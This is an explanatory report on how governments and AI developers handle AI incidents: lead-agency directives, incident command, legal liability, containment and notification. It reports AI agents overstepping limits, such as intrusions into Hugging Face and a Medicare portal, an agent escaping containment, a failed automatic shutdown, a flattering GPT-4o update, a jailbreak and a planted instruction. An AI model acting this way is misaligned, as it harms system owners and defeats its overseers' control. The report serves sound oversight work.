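Barack Obama's directive PPD-41 of July 2016 requires agencies to respond to cyber incidents in parallel, through what the White House (2016) called "concurrent lines of effort". Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response* lists who leads each. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI and a joint investigative task force, leads "threat response", which includes finding out who is responsible and linking related incidents. The Department of Homeland Security leads "asset response", which means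 helping victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. CISA, which now does the asset-response work, compares itself to firefighters and the FBI to the police who look for an arsonist.

Under PPD-41, a White House directive, the lead for each task stays the same when the suspected cause changes, just as firefighters do not have to hand a burning house over to the police when they smell petrol. For a significant incident, the agencies also form a coordination group. Under the directive's annex, the group dissolves when the response no longer needs enhanced coordination or the resources of more than one agency.

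When agencies have parallel responsibilities, some work may be assigned to no one, and each agency has to keep telling the others what it knows. The agencies formed a group to coordinate their response in December 2020, after Russian spies had entered government networks through a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds. Federal auditors later found that the group's shared forum had improved coordination, but that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult. The victim also keeps some decisions, so a federal agency whose public services are harmed by a cyber incident decides when to restart its own system, with advice from the lead agencies.

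| Arrangement | Who leads | Best case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover (PDD-39, 1995) | One agency, then another | The emergency has clear phases, and responders can see when one ends | The transfer comes late or never, or the first owner keeps back information |
| Single leadership (HSPD-5, 2003) | One official coordinates the whole response | Agencies compete for resources or cannot agree | The leader is too far from the facts, or lacks authority over someone who matters |
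| Parallel responsibilities (PPD-41, 2016) | Each agency leads one task throughout | The cause is in doubt, but the tasks are clear | Information moves slowly, and some task has no owner |

### Incident command

All these directives concern relations between agencies in Washington. At the scene, American responders mostly use the Incident Command System, which Californian fire services developed after disastrous wildfires in 1970. HSPD-5 made it the national standard. One incident commander sets the objectives, and separate sections handle operations, planning, logistics and finance. Each person reports to one supervisor, who should supervise only about five people. Responders write a new action plan for each period of work, often twelve or twenty-four hours.

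When several agencies have legal authority over an incident, they can form a unified command. Their representatives agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and a single operations chief carries it out. Each agency keeps its own legal powers and remains responsible for its own staff. PPD-41 mostly relies on goodwill to settle differences between agencies, whereas a unified command requires them to settle those differences in a joint plan before the next operational period begins. No one in the command ranks above the representatives, so if they cannot agree, they must take the dispute to their superiors.

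The system also has rules for transferring command. A more senior or better-qualified person does not take charge simply by arriving. The incoming commander should look over the situation with the outgoing one and receive a full briefing, in person if possible. They then agree on a time and tell everyone involved when the change takes effect. The outgoing commander may stay on in another role. This is useful in an incident that changes character, because the first commander knows what people believed earlier and why.

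The response to the attack on the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 shows how command can pass from rescuers to investigators. The Arlington County fire department commanded the scene while firefighters put out the fire and searched for survivors. FBI agents were there from the first hour and collected evidence within the same command. On 21 September, when the main task had become the search for evidence, the fire department formally handed the site to the FBI, which had by then worked alongside it for ten days.

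In *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009), the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan examined when the system works by comparing its use in five American emergencies: a Californian wildfire in 1993, the Oklahoma City bombing, the Pentagon attack, an outbreak of poultry disease in 2002 and 2003, and Katrina. Moynihan found that although the system is formally a hierarchy, its members still belong to separate organisations, so they share authority and sometimes contest it, and the commander needs their trust as well as their obedience. The system did better where responders had used it before and already knew one another. At the Pentagon, for example, the FBI's main representative was a former firefighter who had trained with the local departments. During Katrina, the scale was vast, many responders in Louisiana had little training in the system, and rival lines of command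 appeared.

Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Katrina was the largest emergency and had some of the least prepared responders, so either its size or their lack of preparation could explain the failure. Moynihan's findings do suggest that a government cannot adopt incident command during an emergency and expect it to work at once. An AI developer's security team, its researchers and the FBI would struggle to use it if they were meeting for the first time, because they have different vocabularies and the researchers may not know what an operations chief is.

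### When nobody intended the break-in

Under the law on air accidents, the FBI takes priority when the signs reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, the same test would have led to opposite results at Hugging Face and OpenAI. At Hugging Face the signs reasonably indicated a crime, so the FBI would have taken priority over an attack that no person had ordered. At OpenAI, staff saw an evaluation behaving oddly but no sign of a crime, so the FBI would not have taken priority. Once the two companies matched their evidence, the case for FBI priority would have weakened just as the event turned out to be more serious than either had thought.

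If no person intended the act, this kind of switch may never happen on the developer's side. The developer then stays in charge of investigating its own product, much as Britain's agriculture ministry stayed in charge of BSE while also looking after beef farmers' interests.

One could argue that the switch should fire anyway, because the developer has committed a crime even if it meant no harm. American lawyers disagree about this. The central offences in the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, require a person to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. It is unclear who that human would be when an agent acts on its own.

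Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the case for treating the July intrusion as a crime at a Senate hearing in September. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes his thought experiment, in which replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts produces something like an indictment and a confession in one. Much of the argument depends on substituting an employee for an agent. The law recognises an employee's intentions, and American courts can hold a company criminally liable for what its employees intentionally do in the course of their work. No court has yet attributed a software agent's aims to the company that runs it in this way, and doing so would be a large step.

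Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that the present statute would not be a suitable basis for a charge. Under the department's guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, and OpenAI's staff did not know on 11 July that their agents were inside Hugging Face. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, replies that this excuse can work only once, because after a second, third or fourth such intrusion developers know what their agents can do, so the next one is at least "knowing".

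Kajunju's argument is somewhat persuasive, and more so against OpenAI than against most companies, because one OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access as early as May. But a developer may know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one is breaking into a particular computer now, and the argument treats these two kinds of knowledge as the same. Lawyers usually call it recklessness when a developer knows about the general risk and ignores it. The CFAA punishes some reckless damage, but only when the person entered the computer intentionally.

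In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered who accesses a website when a person uses it through an AI tool. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the court held on the facts before it that the user accesses the site, not the tool. The law firm adds that much may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the site. The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) tells readers that their agent cannot break hacking law but they might. The ruling suggests that the access should be attributed to whoever is behind the agent. In July that was OpenAI, which ran the agents on its own machines and had no customer to share the responsibility. But a shopper who sends an agent to Amazon wants it to go there, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted agents in Hugging Face's systems. The decision therefore helps to identify a defendant but does not establish intent.

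Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested a different standard to the Associated Press. He compared a developer to a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). This standard fits the facts better than hacking law does, and a civil court could apply something like it. But it would be a poor trigger for the first day of a response, because investigators need weeks to decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

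*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that prosecutors had brought no charges, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to the operators of AI agents. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, since such laws are meant to apply equally to any technology. Other lawyers would rather rely on private lawsuits or on the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore expects prosecutors in Australia to struggle to prove intent for the same reason as in the United States.

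A stricter law could also make incidents harder to investigate. If a developer's knowledge of how its agents tend to behave can make the next intrusion a crime, then employees who record odd test results are creating evidence for a possible prosecution. Some companies would look less closely as a result. Aviation has the same problem and has partly managed it by keeping safety investigators separate from prosecutors, even when both are investigating the same accident.

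A simpler way to decide who takes charge is to use a trigger that doesn't depend on intent. The trigger could be that an agent entered a computer outside its operator's control without permission. A criminal's agent and a runaway test would both meet that condition, so responders could bring in the FBI and CISA before knowing whether the intrusion was deliberate. The FBI would keep investigating whether a person was behind it. If it found that nobody was, its task would end, and the other responders would carry on as before.

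### Who leads in the United States now

As of early December 2026, the US government has no single lead agency for AI incidents. Several bodies have overlapping tasks, and a new group above them mainly makes policy.

Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity, came first, in June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks, most of them about protecting government networks, with a lead agency and due date for each. For the section on securely deploying the most advanced models, the Federal Register (2026) names the Treasury, the defence department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. Assigning tasks with deadlines is different from deciding who takes charge during an incident.

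On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump has called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms more critically, as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves.

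Days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

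The group has 120 days from that meeting on 15 October, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). So the question of who should answer for a model that gets out of control is officially still under study.

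The accord now has some deadlines. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company promised to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. An auditor hired by the company is closer to the evidence than any federal agency, but it works for the party under investigation, and the published terms don't put it in charge of a response.

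PPD-41 still appears to be in force. A presidential directive lasts until a president revokes or replaces it, and there is no public sign that one has. HSPD-5 has the same status, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could still coordinate the whole federal response to an AI incident that grew large enough. The law on sharing information is less certain to last. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share information about threats with one another and with the government. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-November that the act was due to expire in December. If it lapses, companies can still share what they know, but their lawyers will have more reason to delay them. At the time, the Trump AI task force was discussing how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report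 attacks without fear of legal consequences.

If an agent broke into an American bank tomorrow, PPD-41 would assign most of the work to specific agencies. The FBI would look for whoever was responsible and for links with other incidents, which nobody did between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July. CISA would help the bank. Clayton's office would supply intelligence, and Clayton would also chair the task force that deals with the agent's developer. Having one official in both roles may speed up the response, or it may leave that official with two jobs to do at once.

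The directive has no line of effort for the model itself. Someone has to find out why the agent acted as it did, whether copies of it are running elsewhere, and whether it is safe to keep using. The guide that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October advises developers on this, but it is voluntary. Only the developer has the weights, logs and staff to do most of the work, so a public lead would mainly supervise. It would see the evidence early, ask what the company had ruled out and why, and bring in outside experts. Unless the government gives an agency that role, the company whose agent broke in will decide whether the model is safe to keep using.

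## Stopping, rolling back and withdrawing a model

The company that decides whether a model is safe to keep using can also take it out of use in several ways. These range from stopping a single test to cutting off every customer, though people often call all of them "shutting the model down". A responder who picks the wrong one may let the harm continue, stop far more than necessary, or lose the evidence that would explain the incident.

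### Five containment steps

Stopping a run ends one continuous job, such as a training session, an evaluation or an agent's task for a customer. Restricting a feature removes one ability, such as browsing the web, and leaves the rest of the system working. Rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. Withdrawal ends access to a model for some or all users. Locking a model's weights prevents people from running it at all, and deleting the weights makes that permanent.

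| Step | Who can usually order it | Speed | What it stops or undoes | What it cannot undo | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run | On-call staff or an automatic monitor | Seconds to hours | Further actions by the agents in that run | Their past actions, and other runs of the same model | Anything the agents had not yet saved to a log |
| Restricting a feature | The team that runs the product | Minutes to hours | Further use of one ability | Harm through other features | Very little |
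| Rollback | Engineers, usually with a manager's approval | Hours to days | The changes in the latest update | Damage the update has already done, and faults the earlier version shares | The faulty version and its settings, if staff overwrite them |
| Withdrawal | Company leaders, or a government by legal order | Hours | Users' access | Users' past losses, and copies outside the company's control | Customer records that expire before anyone reads them |
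| Locking or deleting weights | Senior research and security staff, a court or a regulator | Minutes for one copy, days to find them all | Anyone's ability to run the model from those copies | Past actions, and copies elsewhere | With deletion, the means to rerun the incident |

Stopping, rolling back or withdrawing a model does not undo the effects it has already had, such as emails an agent has sent or actions a customer has taken on bad advice.

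Some steps work whatever the cause, which makes them especially useful early on. In the invoice case, where an agent forwarded a batch of invoices to an outsider, the developer could have ended the leak on Monday by switching off the agent's email, two days before anyone found the planted instruction. Rolling back to the previous version would have helped only if the latest update had caused the behaviour, and the older version might well have followed the same instruction.

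Restricting a feature also gives a company more time to respond. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot was producing historically false pictures of people, so Google stopped it from generating any images of people but kept the chatbot running. Google began restoring the feature about six months later, which is longer than most companies could withdraw a whole product.

Responders can avoid most of the loss of evidence if they consider it before acting. They can often suspend a run and copy the agents' working notes before ending it. After a rollback, they can store the faulty version securely. Locking weights is usually better than deleting them, because investigators may need to run the model again to find out why it misbehaved. OpenAI kept that option when it locked away the weights of its research model in July 2026. But a thief can still steal a locked copy, and OpenAI says it has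 since been adding controls on access to its weights.

Deletion makes more sense when keeping the model is itself the harm. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop or roll back the copies that other people have downloaded, and it doesn't know who has them.

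In February 2023, Meta offered researchers, but not the public, access to the weights of a language model called LLaMA. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but many people already had the files, and within weeks hobbyists were running versions of the model on laptops.

After a dangerous model's weights are published, responders can still slow its spread. Hosting sites can remove it, cloud companies can refuse to run it, and the developer can release a corrected version. But anyone who has already downloaded the dangerous version can keep it. Responders then have to concentrate on protecting possible victims, for example by repairing the software that the model is good at attacking. Software makers, banks or health authorities may do most of that work, so responsibility for the response is likely to pass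 to them early.

The same independence can help users. If a hospital runs a model from its own copy, nobody can withdraw it. Hugging Face relied on such a model in July 2026, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack. A developer has to weigh that benefit against the loss of control before it publishes a model, because it cannot undo the release afterwards.

### When the shutdown becomes the emergency

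At about 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. Criminals had attacked the company's office network with ransomware, which makes files unusable until the victim pays. Colonial carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A control-room supervisor ordered a shutdown, and by 6:10 staff had stopped all 5,500 miles of the pipeline to keep the attackers away from the equipment that controlled the fuel. Investigators later found no sign that the attackers had reached that equipment.

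The shutdown turned a ransomware attack on one company into a regional fuel shortage. More than 10,000 petrol stations ran dry, partly because worried drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The White House chose the Department of Energy to lead the federal response. The transport department relaxed limits on tanker drivers' working hours, and the environmental agency suspended some fuel standards. Neither measure would have made sense as a response to ransomware alone. Meanwhile, the FBI kept looking for the attackers. Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May, and supplies took several more days to recover.

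The decision to stop was defensible, because nobody knew at six in the morning how far the attackers had got, and damage to the control equipment could have caused a spill or a much longer closure. But in 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million, alleging that Colonial had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting by hand and that this had contributed to the shortage.

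An AI developer could also change the character of an incident by stopping a model. If an on-call engineer stops a model that several hospitals use to schedule surgeries, a software problem becomes a health problem within hours. The engineer may still be right to stop it, but the hospitals need to know how they will work without it, and someone in the health system has to be ready to take charge of the consequences.

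### A quick reversal and a slow repair

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike quickly withdrew a faulty update, but this did not fix many of the computers that had already crashed. The company had sent out a file at 04:09 UTC that made Windows computers crash, and it replaced the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Many kept crashing on restart before they could receive the new file, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, often in person.

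CrowdStrike correctly said early on that it was dealing with a faulty update, not a cyberattack. But the update had already caused problems in other fields. Hospitals postponed appointments, and criminals sent out fake repair instructions. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, far more than its rivals. The US Department of Transportation opened an investigation into how Delta had treated its passengers, for whom the incident had become a matter of consumer rights.

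Like the crashed computers, the changes an AI agent made before a rollback still have to be repaired afterwards. For example, a delivery company's agent might start changing customers' addresses wrongly after an update at noon, and make 40,000 changes before engineers restore the old version at one o'clock. If they logged each old address, a program can put them all back. Otherwise, the company may have to contact 40,000 people, and some parcels will already be on their way to the wrong addresses. The log helps more than a faster rollback would, unless the rollback comes within minutes.

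Releasing an update in stages also reduces the damage. If the company had given the new version 1% of the work for the first hour, it would have had about 400 addresses to correct. CrowdStrike later adopted staged release for this type of file. Staged release is slower, which matters for a security company whose customers want immediate protection from new attacks.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

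On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them excessively. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about a day because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it released the update anyway because automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. In about a week, a complaint about tone had become a possible safety problem. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering people, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health.

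The rollback ended the update's effects on new conversations, but GPT-4o remained in use. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thinking and that the product was defective. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death.

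Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, in May 2024, and their claims include wrongful death and defective design. State governments later sued over similar complaints about ChatGPT in general, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states in October. Tech Policy Press reported that the eight states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

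OpenAI has admitted to faults beyond the April update, saying in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency and that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. But the claims that GPT-4o harmed particular people and that OpenAI is liable are allegations, and most of them do not depend on the update. The update and these allegations are easy to confuse because both involve a model that agrees with its users too readily.

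Rollback was the natural response to what was treated as a bad update, but it makes sense only if the earlier version was acceptable. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits dispute that it was. Clinicians, courts and state attorneys general also came to share responsibility for handling the wider problem with the people who adjusted the model's behaviour.

Withdrawing GPT-4o entirely proved difficult too. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI let paying customers choose the old model again, and it did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. The users most attached to the model may have been most at risk from it, but also least able to cope with losing it suddenly.

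### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had little choice about its best-known model withdrawal. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, it received a US government order concerning Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, describes an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

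Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers "to ensure compliance", presumably because it could not quickly establish everyone's nationality, so an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling. Its other models stayed available. The ban on foreign employees using the models may also have hindered any repair, since it excluded some of the people who understood the models' safeguards.

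The government explained itself mostly through officials and a private letter. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which knows of no earlier use of US export controls of this kind. 9to5Mac, drawing on Axios, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive that export controls would apply to both models, and that anyone would need a licence to export them or transfer them within the country.

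The two sides named different models as the problem. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the method it had examined found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

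Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the problem small. If the problem was small, though, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another company's model. The government may have known about something worse, and Anthropic was unsure whether it had seen all the evidence, since it only believed that the report it referred to was the basis of the directive.

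By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic was restoring access, nearly three weeks after the order. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that the department had never explained the controls. Zafar also traced the restrictions to the Pentagon's earlier decision to flag Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which suggests a longer dispute than the one over a jailbreak. Nobody has said publicly what changed between 12 June and 1 July, so other developers cannot tell what they would have to fix to avoid or end a similar order.

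If the withdrawal had lasted longer, the models' records might have been deleted. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. After 30 days without users, the last of that data would have been due for deletion unless someone had ordered the company to keep it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its research in the summer and autumn of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the first pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what else could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest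 models it meant to release.

OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company made the announcement, as were many jobs involving an upcoming model called Astra, which might have been exceptionally good at cyberattacks. OpenAI had decided on the pause itself, and it reported great costs and delays.

The August announcement also made pausing the default when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation, Fortune (2026) reports. On 27 June, before this rule, staff had looked into an alert and let the run continue.

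An incident on 20 September tested that approach. An agent in training contacted a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no live internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run continued about two hours too long. A person who sees an alert and expects a machine to act on it has less reason to check that the run has stopped.

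IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) describes a slightly broader stop, quoting Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, as saying that "all inference", meaning any running of those models, had stopped. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped its limits, and planned to start a new run instead.

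OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, which made the reason for the pause easy to misread. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presented the pause and the disclosure together, while OpenAI's own incident report tied the pause to the escape of 20 September. Both accounts may be partly right, since public pressure gives a company more reason to stop, but only the escape had a stated fault to repair.

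*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI planned to confirm that it had fixed the gap and to have people test the system by attacking it. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. These conditions are stricter than the one in early July, when OpenAI repaired a software flaw and restarted two days later, but OpenAI still judged for itself whether it had met them.

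In November the company announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), adds that the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while public services have separate means of taking a model down. The system would have helped in September if the problem was that a stop order did not take effect, but it could not have helped on 27 June, when staff decided that no stop was needed.

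Anthropic at first said that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company believed those safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic paused some training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

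In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had found that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use, though it called the impact minimal. The company could keep evaluating its models without this access, but it would learn less about how they behave on the real internet.

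No public authority ordered any of these research stops. Condon reported that President Trump, asked about AI in late September, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Three months earlier, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. Export controls already let the administration limit who could use a model, but they do not obviously apply to an agent that escapes its developer's own test. Some members of Congress want the government to have a more direct power, and Rep. Ted Lieu's office has drawn attention to a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

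### Stopping early when people depend on the model

Responders have good reason to stop a system early and broadly. In the first hours they seldom know which part is at fault, and a narrow stop protects people only if responders have guessed correctly. In July 2026 OpenAI found a version of its research model still running several days after it thought it had shut down the whole model family. A broad stop also gives staff time to read the evidence while nothing new is happening.

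Broad stops are easiest to justify in research, where the developer bears most of the harm. Even there, they interrupt work that might make the models safer, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment jobs priority when it started moving work into its more secure environments. Once the public uses a model, a stop may also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident, including those defending computers against attack or doing other urgent work.

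A company can reduce that harm by preparing a fallback, which is another way of doing the same work while the model is unavailable. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and its staff suspect that the model is missing some. Waiting a day for proof would cost the chain €1 million if the model is faulty. Stopping the model for that day would cost €200,000, because pharmacists would have to check everything by hand and many customers would go elsewhere. By the rule that compares the cost of acting with the cost of waiting, the chain should stop the model only if the chance of a fault is above 20%.

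If the chain instead has a simpler checking program ready and its staff have practised with it, a day without the model costs €20,000 and the threshold falls to 2%. The chain can then act on a much weaker suspicion, so it will often act sooner. If practice costs €50,000 a year, a single one-day stop saves enough to pay for more than three years of it.

The practice matters because a fallback that looks adequate in a plan can fail in use. Staff who have relied on a model for two years may have forgotten how to work without it. A replacement model may need different instructions, or may be too slow when every customer switches to it on the same day. The chain could check for these problems by turning the model off for an hour on a quiet morning, with extra pharmacists present in case the fallback misses something. It should test the stop itself at the same time, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown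 failed when the company needed it.

A fallback should also share as few dependencies as possible with the model it replaces. An earlier version of the model may have the same fault, and a rival's model may run in the same data centre. One legal order can remove several models together. A customer who kept Mythos 5 as a backup for Fable 5 would have lost both on the evening of 12 June. A customer who had practised with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, could have kept working.

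## Whom to tell, and when, while the facts are changing

People affected by an AI incident often have no sign of it. Customers who lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 knew at once, because the models stopped working. But an agent can copy files from a website and finish within an hour, and the website's owner may find out only if the agent's developer gets in touch. The developer has to decide whom to tell, and how soon, while it is still working out what happened.

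### Three audiences with different needs

Affected parties need to be told early so that they can act. A hospital that learns of an intruder can change its passwords, save its logs before they expire, and check things the developer cannot see from outside. The first notice can be incomplete, but it needs to come from someone the hospital can call back.

Notifying an authority mostly helps people other than the first victim. A cybersecurity agency may have similar reports from elsewhere, can warn other likely targets, and may have to take over if the incident changes character. Most legal deadlines for AI incidents are for notifying authorities.

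Public disclosure reaches people whom nobody can identify in advance. Hugging Face's public notice reached OpenAI in July 2026, when neither company knew whose agents had broken in. Disclosure also lets the public judge how a company or a government behaved. It is the hardest of the three to take back. In 2011, German officials wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for an E. coli outbreak, and withdrawing the claim did not undo the growers' losses. A company therefore has more reason to wait for firm facts before it publishes than before it contacts the victim.

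### The Medicare statistics case

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental, internal-only model by having it answer research questions from published statistics. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figures.

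The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). It then retrieved both public and non-public data from Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Both happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The times come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

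After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier runs for other victims. Its security team had written up the Medicare episode by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" 29 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address where the public can report security problems.

Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and nobody noticed the email on Thursday. The cybersecurity team found it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday. On Monday, the team began testing whether the flaw was real, and its head first warned other technology executives. The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. That day Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press reports.

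The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email. On 22 September, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time.

Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the manner of the notification unacceptable. OpenAI's email arrived 84 days after the access. For the first 55 days, OpenAI had not yet documented the intrusion, so a faster notification procedure could have shortened only the other 29. The government then took two more weeks to tell the public.

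The government's delay was probably longer because OpenAI emailed a mailbox for vulnerability reports. Services Australia followed the usual procedure for such reports, which is to check that the vulnerability exists. But OpenAI had also written that a model had already used the vulnerability to read files on the server. That made the email a report of an intrusion, and nobody needed to reproduce the vulnerability before telling the national cyber agency. OpenAI's own responders had similarly mistaken an intrusion for a vulnerability on 5 July. A phone call to the Signals Directorate would probably have saved several days.

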